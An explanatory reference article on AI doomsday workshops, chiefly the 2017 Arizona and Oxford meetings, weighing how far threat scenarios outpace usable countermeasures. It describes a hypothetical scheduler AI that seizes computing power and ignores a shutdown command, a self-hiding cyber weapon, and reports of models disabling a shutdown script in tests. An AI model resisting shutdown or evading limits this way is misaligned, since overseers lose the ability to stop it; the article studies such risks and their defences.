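# AI Doomsday Workshops and the Gap Between Naming Threats and Designing Countermeasures

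## What threat workshops produce and how to judge a countermeasure

An AI threat workshop is a meeting where invited experts, usually a mix of AI researchers and security and policy specialists, imagine how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and try to work out how to prevent it. Such meetings have taken place since 2017. By several accounts, the experts can think of many catastrophes in an afternoon but few defences that anyone could use. After an early workshop in Arizona in 2017, a participant told Bloomberg, in a report that TechCentral carried, that the defenders had not fared well against one of the attacks. Whether it is fair to say that workshops in general produce more threats than defences depends a good deal on what counts as each.

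### Scenarios, models and teams

A threat scenario describes a course of events, from a starting condition to a harm, in which AI plays a necessary part. "AI starts a nuclear war" is not yet a scenario because it names a harm without the events that lead to it. Researchers at the policy institute RAND came closer in 2025, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article. They concluded that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict protections, but that this could change if AI models joined the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access to it. This version includes steps that a defender can examine individually.

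A threat model is a structured account of who or what causes a harm, with which capabilities and by which steps. One threat model can yield many scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's procedure for developing them. The company starts from a catastrophic outcome, develops scenarios that would lead to it, including different ones for attackers of high and low skill, and identifies the capabilities an attacker would need. It also holds workshops with experts to find outcomes and scenarios it has missed. When a workshop finds a new one, the company designs new assessments, which can reveal a danger, though removing it takes separate work.

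*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are, so countermeasures can address these factors as well as the AI model.

Many workshops divide their participants into a red team, which argues for the attack or failure, and a blue team, which argues for the defence. The term "red team" can mislead, because inside AI companies "red teaming" often means attacking a real model to find its weaknesses. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) found that documents on AI risk use the term for different actions by different people. A workshop's red team only argues, so the blue team's defence is tested only against arguments.

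In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in a crisis. The organisers release news in stages, and the players decide what to do with what they know so far. Afterwards, someone writes an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should be done about it. The exercise usually begins after prevention has failed, so players tend to learn more about responding to a crisis than about preventing one.

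### The catastrophes usually discussed

Most lists of AI catastrophes can be reduced to a few categories. In a 2025 framework, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sort the dangers into misuse, accident, loss of control and systemic risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes both that framework and a paper by Chin that distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control.

Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or write malicious software. An accident happens when a system fails at a task people trusted it with, for example in a hospital or a power grid, without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Its best-known illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible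 turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The AI has no malice and harms people only because they are in the way.

Humans can also lose influence slowly, without a dramatic moment. People hand one key decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer shape their own lives. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes this as becoming "cognitively enfeebled". It is hard for a defender to say where to interrupt this process, since each handover may look sensible by itself.

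Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments for such catastrophes "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety in 2026, believes in the danger but still found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". If that experience is typical, the complaint that workshops produce threats easily needs a qualification, because threats are easy to name but full scenarios, including the steps that lead to catastrophe, may be nearly as scarce as defences.

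### A yardstick for countermeasures

A countermeasure is an action that makes a scenario less likely or less harmful. A safeguard is a countermeasure that a developer applies to its own model, by limiting access, training the model to refuse certain requests or protecting the model's files. The definition of a countermeasure is deliberately broad, but too broad for judging what a workshop has achieved, because even "be careful" would count.

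This reference therefore applies a stricter test of its own to the cases that follow, one that no workshop set out to meet. For a countermeasure to be usable, its proposer must specify which step in the scenario it breaks, who must act, what it requires in money, time and lost uses of AI, how one could tell that it works, and who is accountable for it. The test separates action from accountability because they often fall to different people. For example, an engineer installs a filter, and a chief executive or a minister has to explain why it failed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

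Two proposals against an AI-assisted biological attack show the difference. One is "improve international cooperation". The other is an outside check on how well AI companies block dangerous requests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its systems had blocked a request for its model Claude to help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. To test such blocking, an independent laboratory would send a company's model disguised requests of this kind every few months, and the company would publish the share that got through.

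| | "Improve international cooperation" | Block help with making pathogens more harmful, with an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Step it breaks | None named | The attacker gets design help from the model |
| Who must act | Governments in general | The company that runs the model |
| Cost | Not stated | Staff, testing, and some legitimate vaccine research that the model also refuses |
| How one could tell that it works | No test | The share of disguised requests that the model answers |
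| Who answers for it | Nobody in particular | A named executive who signs the published results |

The yardstick measures how finished a proposal is, but not how much harm it would prevent, which is harder to judge. The blocking measure passes but may still do little, because an attacker can use another company's model or one that anybody can download and run without the filter. Cooperation between states might eventually do far more good, and that proposal could be finished too. For example, two governments could each name an office that must warn the other government within a day of a suspected AI-assisted outbreak, pay for its staff, and rehearse the warning twice a year.

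Actual laws tend to be only partly specific. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish risk assessments and protocols tied to those thresholds. Catastrophic risks are those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws say who must act, and publication gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. The description by Jackson and colleagues doesn't say which step in a scenario each protocol should break, and it gives no costs.

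### Whether the gap can be counted

If experts produce more threats than countermeasures, the difference might show up in two catalogues built by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its partners. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. The companion catalogue by Saeri and colleagues holds 831 mitigations, their word for countermeasures, from 13 documents. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT laboratory, said in an MIT CSAIL announcement that the group wanted to notice if everyone was working on one type of risk and overlooking others.

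There are about two risks for every mitigation, but this ratio doesn't confirm a gap between naming threats and designing countermeasures, because the totals reflect how much the researchers read. The sources for risks average about 23 risks per document, while the sources for mitigations average 64 mitigations. The first version of the risk database, in August 2024, had roughly 770 entries from 43 documents. By December 2025 the count had more than doubled because the researchers had added 31 documents, not because there were twice as many dangers.

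The group also gathered the two sets in different ways. To collect the risks for *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues registered a protocol in advance, searched the Scopus index and seven preprint servers, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts what was missing. The search initially returned more than 17,000 documents. A single reviewer then extracted each risk as presented in its source. For the mitigations, the team hand-picked documents it considered foundational and screened them informally. It tried using language models for the extraction, but they sometimes invented, merged or dropped entries, so people did it instead.

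The catalogue draws on only 13 sources, so the choice of each one strongly affects the ratio of risks to mitigations. A profile from the US standards institute NIST supplied 203 mitigations and a British government paper supplied 170, together 45 per cent of the catalogue. Without those two documents, there would be nearly four risks for every mitigation. The team plans a systematic review after this quick scan, which will presumably change the ratio again.

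Better searching would not fix the problems with the entries themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries in the risk database overlap, and its makers acknowledge that writers use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The database's categories overlap too. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. One countermeasure can also address many risks. A company that prevents the theft of its model's files blocks every scenario that begins with a stolen model, whether it ends in malware or an epidemic. A single scenario may also need several countermeasures in case one fails.

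A threat with few catalogued countermeasures is not necessarily neglected. In the April 2025 version of the database, 7 per cent of the risks, roughly a hundred, concerned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. The mitigation catalogue has nine entries under "model alignment", the attempt to make AI systems follow human values and intentions. But Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists training from human feedback as one example under this heading, and that single item covers a large body of technical work.

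Fewer than 831 of the catalogue's entries meet this standard, though how many fewer is unknown. Many do not specify which risk they address, let alone which step they break. The catalogue does not evaluate effectiveness or cost. It files 125 entries under "risk management", a term that the source documents define inconsistently, and it includes conditions such as "safety culture" that are hard to turn into actions. The database also does not rate how likely or how severe each risk is.

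The catalogue changes with the kind of source. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) started from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. It had to add four categories to the MIT scheme, including legal enforcement, financial controls, and "avoidance and denial". About 40 per cent of the labels assigned marked patterns that the original scheme lacked. Companies do respond to incidents by denying them, but a denial makes no scenario less likely, so a count that includes denials measures reactions rather than countermeasures.

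Estimating how much countermeasures reduce risk is a more promising way to judge them than counting them. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, they put that chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five remained above 10 per cent.

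So these experts do not think that workable measures are lacking across the board, which counts against the strong form of the complaint. But the five remaining risks include dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, which are central to what threat workshops discuss, and all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. These figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, and the researchers describe the 10 per cent line as a reference level, cautioning that small changes in how they defined severity could push a risk across it. The experts also judged a future with mitigations as a whole, so we cannot tell from their estimates which measure would lower a probability, who would have to take it or what the trade-offs would be. To learn that, we have to trace what happened to particular proposals after particular meetings.

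## The 2017 Arizona workshop of attackers and defenders

The workshop, "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes", took place at Arizona State University in Tempe from 24 to 26 February 2017. Its organisers were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who directed the university's Origins Project, a programme of scientific meetings and public events. Tallinn and Elon Musk contributed money. Planning had begun about two years earlier, and some of the gloomier backers thought Horvitz too optimistic, Krauss told Bloomberg in a report carried by TechCentral.

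Bloomberg reported about 40 attendees. The Origins Project's participant list, *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017), has 29 participants, nine observers and three contributors who could not attend. Of the 29 participants, twelve worked at universities, six at organisations concerned with existential risk and four at Microsoft Research. Three came from defence and intelligence, one each from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies and a NATO cyber defence centre. Nobody on the list worked for a stock exchange, a financial regulator, a hospital or an election authority, although the group discussed markets, medicine and elections.

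### How the organisers set the task

Before the workshop, participants were asked to submit worst-case scenarios that were realistic, based on technology that existed or looked possible, and set five to 25 years ahead. Bloomberg described a contest in which the people who submitted the "winning" nightmares led the panels. *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss and Huggins, 2017), an email sent four days before the opening, described a less competitive process. The organisers had pooled the submissions with their own ideas into six areas and chosen a chair for each by interest and background. Some individual submissions survived the pooling, including one on the stock market by the computer scientist Michael Wellman, according to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*. Neither Bloomberg nor the email mentions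 any request for countermeasures at this stage.

The Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a 20-page briefing for participants, describes the six areas. Like the email, it became public through the Justice Department's releases of the Epstein files and the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025). The first area was market manipulation by automated traders. The second was propaganda that AI tailors to each reader, together with faked voices, faces and writing. The third was a war that starts because military systems under time pressure react to a false signal. The fourth was cyberattacks. The fifth was an AI system that takes over computing resources as a side effect of an ordinary task. The sixth was a slow loss of human agency, which the briefing illustrated with a story about a medical adviser that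 doctors and patients come to depend on.

Each area had a red subgroup for attack and a blue subgroup for defence, usually with four people in each. Most participants served in two areas, and six of them were on the red side in one and the blue side in the other. The lists have 25 red places and 26 blue ones, so the defenders were not outnumbered. They were also largely the same sort of people as the attackers.

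The organisers asked the red subgroups for ways to make an outcome more damaging, longer-lasting or harder to address, including arguments for why an attempt to disrupt it would fail. The blue subgroups had to think about how to prevent the outcome, make it less likely or limit the damage through designs, best practices, regulation or treaties. They also had to look for evidence that could serve as an early warning. The organisers plainly cared about defence, since their email spends more than twice as many words on the blue task as on the red one. But they did not ask the defenders what a countermeasure would cost or who would have to carry it out.

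On Friday the six teams met one after another for 30 minutes each, and they could continue after dinner if they liked. Each outcome then had 85 minutes on Saturday or on Sunday morning: 10 for the chair's presentation, 15 for the blue panel, 15 for the red panel and 45 for open discussion. A blue panel of four defenders had less than four minutes per person. The red panel spoke next and could criticize a proposal almost at once, but the defenders had to wait for the open discussion to respond or repair it.

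### A cyber weapon that hides

Kathleen Fisher, who chaired the computer science department at Tufts University, led the session on cyberattacks. The weapon in the briefing is a program that a state builds to enter an enemy's networks, stay hidden and disable things once a conflict begins. These networks tend to be cut off from the outside, so the program can rarely contact its makers and must act on whatever information it finds. The makers therefore give it a loosely worded mission, the ability to copy itself, and hidden reserves from which it can rebuild after defenders delete part of it.

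Most of the harm in this scenario comes later, and the makers do not intend it. Criminals get the technology and use it against banks or police investigations, or a copy misjudges its surroundings and takes down a flight control centre or a stock exchange. Once the program is loose on the open internet, removing it might be prohibitively expensive. The briefing predicted such weapons in less than 15 years. It cited as evidence the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's August 2016 contest for programs that attack and defend software by themselves. The winning program then finished last against human teams, but chess and Go programs had also been worse than people at first.

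Bloomberg reported that the blue team responded that an attack of this kind needs advanced AI, and that the computing power and communication this requires would make the attack easier to detect. The red team replied that the attackers could hide behind harmless-looking activity, for instance by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game, presumably because the game would account for the extra traffic and processing.

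The blue team's answer identifies a step to disrupt, the concealment on which the rest of the attack depends, but at least in the reported version it goes no further. Someone would have to watch for unusual computing. That could be cloud companies, network operators or a government agency, each of which sees different things and would need different powers. Watching also costs money and produces false alarms. One could test the watchers by hiding a harmless program in a practice network and recording how often they find it, but Bloomberg reported no such proposal. The reported answer also makes nobody responsible if the watchers fail. The briefing had already weakened half of the blue team's argument, because the weapon it describes needs very little outside communication.

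The red team's reply was just as untested. A game with enough players to hide a large attack is conspicuous, and security companies can reverse-engineer it. But in a 15-minute panel, a plausible objection is enough to make a defence seem to fail, and nobody had to show that the game trick would work.

The briefing already contained a better candidate for a countermeasure. It suggested that designers build in "kill switches", limited lifetimes or other restrictions, in case a weapon went out of control. This identifies a step (the program keeps running after its mission) and an actor (whoever builds it). It also hints at the drawback, since the briefing described such a weapon as very hard to restrict and keep useful. But the proposal gives no one outside the state building the weapon a way to check that the switch exists, and it makes no one responsible if the switch fails. Nor would it stop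 criminals from removing the restriction. The public record does not show whether the blue team took up the idea.

### Manipulated markets

Wellman's much shorter scenario was about market manipulation. Financial markets run almost entirely on computers, and traders have a strong incentive to take slow humans out of the decisions. People already manipulate markets by hand, for example by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand with orders they intend to cancel. AI could do this on a larger scale and in many places at once, while continually changing its methods to evade detection.

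The blue team proposed treating the manipulators like malware and checking for them against a database of known types of attack, much as antivirus programs have long done. Wellman, who had invented the threat, told Bloomberg that the approach could be useful in finance.

This proposal comes closer to meeting the yardstick than the answer to the cyber weapon does. It would interrupt the step at which manipulation goes unnoticed, and one could measure how well it works by running old fraud cases through it and counting the matches. An exchange or a regulator would be the natural keeper of the database, but Bloomberg names neither and does not report who would pay or whether competing exchanges would share what they know about attacks on themselves. The more serious problem is that the database would contain only attacks someone has already seen, while the danger Wellman described was a manipulator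 that adapts. The blue team's idea would not catch the first use of a new method, but it would probably catch imitators and repeat offenders. That is still useful, and companies buy antivirus programs despite the same weakness.

The organisers had seen this coming. One of their questions for the session was how adversaries might thwart attempts to protect the markets.

### A scheduler that takes over the data centres

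The fifth area involves no attacker. The briefing started from two ideas in the theory of advanced AI. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's goal can be entirely unrelated to how capable the system is. The second is that a wide range of goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The briefing illustrated these ideas with a story about a technology company.

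The company runs data centres in several places and needs software to assign each incoming task to a machine. One of its teams builds the scheduler with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. The score depends on how quickly tasks finish, with urgent ones counting for more. The scheduler's own learning process also needs machines, and in testing it runs on a fixed set without problems. Some months after launch, the system runs short of memory, and an engineer moves it to a setting where it can spread across the data centres like any other task. The scheduler now controls how much computing power its own process gets, and more power improves its score. It starts more and more copies of the process and gives them very high priority. When the engineers notice, they send a shutdown command, but it enters the queue as another task and the scheduler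 never assigns it to a machine. The staff have to switch off the servers by hand, including some in remote places.

The blue team's response to this scenario is unknown. The engineers in the story impose the obvious defence, a hard limit on resources, but the briefing lists several ways around it, including disguising tasks as other tasks and manipulating users. The story is specific enough, though, that a reader can find other places to intervene. The shutdown command fails because it travels through the system it is supposed to stop. A company could send such commands by a separate route that the scheduler does not control. Its infrastructure team would have to build and maintain that route, which would take some engineering time and spare hardware. A drill every few months would show whether the route works, and a named manager could sign the results. Designing this countermeasure took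 no special insight, and it is complete by the yardstick, at least for the last step of the story.

The sixth area was also detailed, but the detail helps much less. The medical adviser begins around 2017 as a device that listens to consultations and offers suggestions. By 2030 the law requires doctors to give it their own data and their patients', and courts have ruled that its benefits to humanity outweigh the deaths it causes. By 2040 it has started to alter patients' beliefs and behaviour, and by 2050 opaque systems largely govern how people live. Most people are healthier and happier, and live longer. A defender could object to the law or the court rulings, but would have to argue against better health each time.

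### Counting the words in the briefing

To test whether the organisers prepared the threats more thoroughly than the defences, we counted the words in each area of the briefing that describe a threat, and the words under "Discussion" and "Potential Goals" that ask for countermeasures. The totals are approximate because the public text is a machine transcription with some errors, and a few sentences could be counted as either.

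| Area | Words describing the threat | Words asking for countermeasures | Threat words for each countermeasure word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | 204 | 35 | 6 |
| Democracy and information | 1,339 | 116 | 12 |
| War and peace | 450 | 36 | 13 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,155 | 53 | 41 |
| Goals and side effects | 480 | 50 | 10 |
| Loss of human agency | 1,848 | 36 | 51 |
| All six | 6,476 | 326 | 20 |

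Even under the two headings meant for discussion, about 110 more words are requests for something else, mostly more threats or a better understanding of them.

The striking 20-to-1 ratio measures preparation for the workshop. Participants were supposed to supply the defences when they met, so a briefing full of answers would have defeated the purpose. The count also leaves out ideas for defence in the threat descriptions, such as the kill switches and a 2012 Pentagon directive on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. Long threat descriptions can also help defenders, as the scheduler example shows.

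The count does show that the two sides started with different material. A red subgroup in the cyber session arrived with several pages describing a worked-out attack, to which two of its four members had contributed. The blue subgroup had three questions, one of which was partly about new threats. The organisers told participants that some descriptions were more specific than others. They gave the most guidance to the defenders of democracy, who were to look for "blueprints for institutional interventions" and ways to coordinate advertisers, political parties, media outlets and digital platforms. No other request for countermeasures in the briefing lists the organisations that would have to act.

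### How one verdict became a general finding

Nearly everything the public learned about the 2017 sessions came from Bloomberg's report of 2 March. John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, judged that the blue team had done "not well", but he was speaking only about the cyber weapon. According to the briefing's team lists, he was on the red team in that session, though his verdict may well have been fair. Fisher, who explained to Bloomberg why the blue team's argument had failed, had contributed to the scenario. Bloomberg's report doesn't mention any of the four defenders.

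Bloomberg reported no overall verdict on the workshop. The only judgment it printed of the market session was Wellman's, which was mildly favourable, and it did not describe the defenders' replies in the other four sessions.

Later articles put more emphasis on the lack of solutions than Bloomberg's report had. In *World's top AI experts met to discuss Doomsday scenarios, and solutions*, published twelve days after that report, Griffin (2017) wrote that it is easy to show how AI will destroy the world and hard to find a solution, and that solutions at the workshop seemed "horribly lacking". Griffin also applied Launchbury's remark to the blue team's efforts in general, and added to Wellman's comment on the database that it raised more questions than it answered, which has no basis in Bloomberg's text. Mysterious Universe's *AI Researchers Hold a Scary Doomsday Workshop* called defences "expectedly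 more difficult" than threats and described the database of attack types as a database of hackers. Futurism's *Imagining AI's Doomsday* cited the lack of sufficient solutions as a sign of how unprepared the world was, with the cyber session as its only example.

RT's *'Who's in control?' Scientists gather to discuss AI doomsday scenarios* was more measured. It reported that some of the defenders' solutions seemed viable and others were lacking, which fits the two sessions Bloomberg described. But RT attributed this assessment to Launchbury, whom Bloomberg had cited on only one session.

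These four articles reuse Bloomberg's examples and add no new witness to the closed sessions, so they should not count as additional evidence. Two of them, RT's and Mysterious Universe's, gave the workshop the name of a different event, a public debate that Krauss, Horvitz and Tallinn held on the Saturday evening. ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* advertised that debate with tickets at $12 to $45. Griffin and Futurism described a single red team against a single blue one, which makes it sound as if the defenders lost one overall contest. The record shows only that, of six blue teams, one gave an answer that an opponent thought poor and one gave an answer that the scenario's author thought useful. The public does not know what the other four said.

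### What came out of the meeting

The most positive account is by CSER, two of whose researchers chaired sessions. It reported "numerous actionable take-home messages". Its two examples were that the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity should be explored further and that there was scope for new kinds of regulation in fields such as automated finance and healthcare.

Neither is a countermeasure yet. The first is a research topic. The second points to fields where an existing regulator could act, and it might lead to a rule on automated trading, but CSER did not say what such a rule would require or which step in Wellman's scenario it would interrupt. Launchbury hoped that the presence of policy figures would lead to concrete steps, like agreements on rules of engagement for cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops, but the governments concerned would still have to negotiate the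 terms.

Krauss came away from the workshop thinking that "some things we think of as cataclysmic may turn out to be just fine," as he told Bloomberg. He did not say which threats he meant. If the discussions persuaded experts to drop a threat, that was a useful result even without a countermeasure, because it frees effort for the other threats.

CSER's page also directs readers to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that four Arizona participants helped write, but that report came from a workshop held in Oxford a few days earlier.

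The Origins Project planned to publish materials from the closed sessions, Bloomberg reported, and was considering further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. The promise was credible because the project had published workshop material before. The Origins Project (2016) described in its newsletter an open-access Education Portal, launched in 2015 to carry material from its private workshops. The portal already had material from an April 2014 meeting on violence and a February 2015 meeting on extinctions. A third collection was to follow from a March 2016 workshop on pattern processing, which Horvitz had helped to arrange.

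The AI sessions seem to have produced no published report, recording or slides, and no follow-up workshop. In September 2018 the university moved the Origins Project into an initiative on the future of humans in space (ASU News, *Origins Project will be transitioned into ASU's Interplanetary Initiative*, 2018). The announcement praised the team's skill with events and public communication but did not mention the AI workshop or the portal. The reorganisation may explain why nothing was published, but it came 19 months after the workshop, and nobody has given a reason. The briefing only records what participants read before they met, so if a blue team did come up with a good countermeasure that weekend, people outside the workshop had no way to learn about it.

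### The six threats since 2017

Of the six threats, the one to democracy and information has materialised most fully. According to the briefing, by 2030 anyone would probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that read as if a close friend had written it. Chatbots could do this by 2023. In January 2024, telephone calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged voters in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary election. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, and it later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. The rule specifies an action, who is responsible for it and a penalty, but it covers only telephone calls, so faked videos on social media fall under other laws.

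Parts of the cyber scenario have also happened. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Developers can close the accounts of such users, and defenders use similar AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. DARPA's second contest for that purpose ended in August 2025. A weapon that survives on the open internet beyond anyone's control is still hypothetical, as far as is publicly known.

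The evidence on markets is thinner. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices in May 2023, but nobody has shown that its maker wanted to profit. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, and could do so decades before the workshop. No known war has started from a false signal to an AI system. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side has a way to check that the other complies.

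Some AI models have behaved like the scheduler in laboratory tests. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some OpenAI models disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working. The simplest defence is still a separate way to cut the power. Many people now ask chatbots about their health, but unlike with the medical adviser, they do so by choice, and doctors may ignore the answers. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices. It applies to one product at a time, whereas in the Arizona scenario people lose control even though the products work well.

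## The 2017 Oxford workshop and choosing countermeasures by expert vote

Five days before the Arizona workshop opened, a similar group met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge chaired the workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", on 19 and 20 February 2017. Far more is known about this meeting than about the Arizona one because the participants wrote up the results. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sets out the threats and some possible responses in about 100 pages.

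The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, mostly about risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon the participants split into groups twice, first to discuss threat scenarios and then defences. On the second day a smaller group met to decide what to do next. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The vote was meant to focus the writing of the report.

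Defence therefore got as many sessions as attack, plus a second day, and nobody had to answer an opponent within minutes as the Arizona defenders did. Some of the people who would have to act also attended, as seven of the 36 listed participants worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. No listed participant came from a government or a police force, although several of the measures would need government or police action.

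The published account of the vote is one sentence long and omits the number of voters, the options and the tally, so readers cannot tell which measures won easily, which won narrowly and which lost. Sixteen of the report's 26 authors had attended the workshop, and they also drew on their own research before and after it. The vote settled what they would write about but did not establish whether any measure would work.

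### Four recommendations and seventeen questions

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse of AI that existed in 2018 or looked plausible within five years. They left out unemployment, accidents and races between developers. They sorted the remaining threats into digital security (such as automated emails that trick a particular person into giving up a password), physical security (such as swarms of small drones) and political security (such as propaganda aimed at individual voters).

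*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* makes four main recommendations, all very general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

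None of these would block a step in any scenario. They were meant to prevent a stalemate that worried people at the workshop, in which policymakers who do not understand the technology write bad rules and researchers avoid the subject for fear of bad publicity and premature regulation. That is a sensible aim, but achieving it would only make countermeasures easier to design.

The more specific ideas come under four "priority areas for further research": learning from the cybersecurity community, rethinking how openly researchers publish, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. These areas contain 18 topics, 17 of them phrased as questions. Under whistleblowing, for instance, the authors ask how well legal protections have worked in other fields and how, "if at all", they might help with AI. The exception is red teaming, which here means attacking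 real systems to find their flaws. The authors say developers should make it a priority.

An appendix adds more questions to each topic. A dozen concern central access, the idea that people should use powerful AI through a provider's service without receiving a copy. These include who might object and whether people without access could build the technology themselves.

The report deliberately posed these measures as questions. It stated that the aim was to draw attention to possible measures, without making very specific proposals that might not be viable. This was honest, since in early 2018 hardly anyone had tried such measures on AI. But the report did not say who should answer each question or by when, so it left most of the design work for later.

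### When defences are likely to win

In the report, Brundage and colleagues also conjectured that defences would succeed where solutions are visible, require little new coordination and fit people's existing incentives.

Spam is an example of a threat that companies have both the means and the incentive to stop. Email companies can see it, have the data to recognise it, and lose customers if they let it through. They can also install a filter without a treaty or a competitor's permission. The incentives are weaker for securing household devices. An attacker can take over thousands of badly protected cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic. The website's owner suffers but cannot repair the cameras, and the cameras' owners may never notice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that regulation might have to correct incentives of this kind.

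They also expected protection to be uneven. A single organisation can adopt some defences as soon as they are affordable, so governments and large companies would get them first. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would have to wait until ordinary products included them. They thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

The conjecture is more useful than most of the recommendations because it makes a rough prediction, but it is a little too easy to confirm, since people can usually find an incentive for a defence after it has been adopted. Five of the report's ideas can serve as a first test.

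### What happened to five of the ideas

**Red teaming** has spread furthest. By May 2023 it was common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). That July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release. An executive order then required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

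The report deserves some credit for passing on the idea of red teaming, which it describes as a common tool in cybersecurity and the military. Companies with security departments would probably have tried it on AI anyway, but several people did carry the idea into the industry. Brundage had moved to OpenAI by 2020, and his co-authors Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped found Anthropic in 2021.

**Central access** is now how most leading developers sell their models. The customer sends a request to the developer's computers and gets back an answer. The developer can limit the number of requests, forbid harmful uses and close accounts. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that companies were already selling image recognition this way. When OpenAI did the same with its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it said misuse would be easier to stop, but it also gave two reasons unrelated to misuse: the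 income would pay for research, and the model was too large for most people to run.

Central access, like a filter on one company's model, doesn't restrict models that anyone can download. The authors warned that outsiders might also reconstruct a model by questioning it often enough. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its own models on answers from OpenAI's.

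**Review before publication** has had a more mixed history, and it has the closest link to the report. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages until November. Amodei, Clark and Brundage helped write the announcement. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require a statement on the wider effects of each paper, but replaced it with a checklist a year later.

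Brundage and colleagues had warned developers not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really serves competition. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Brundage and colleagues had also given copying a particular person's voice as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. Within about five years it was a cheap commercial product, and it was used to make the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

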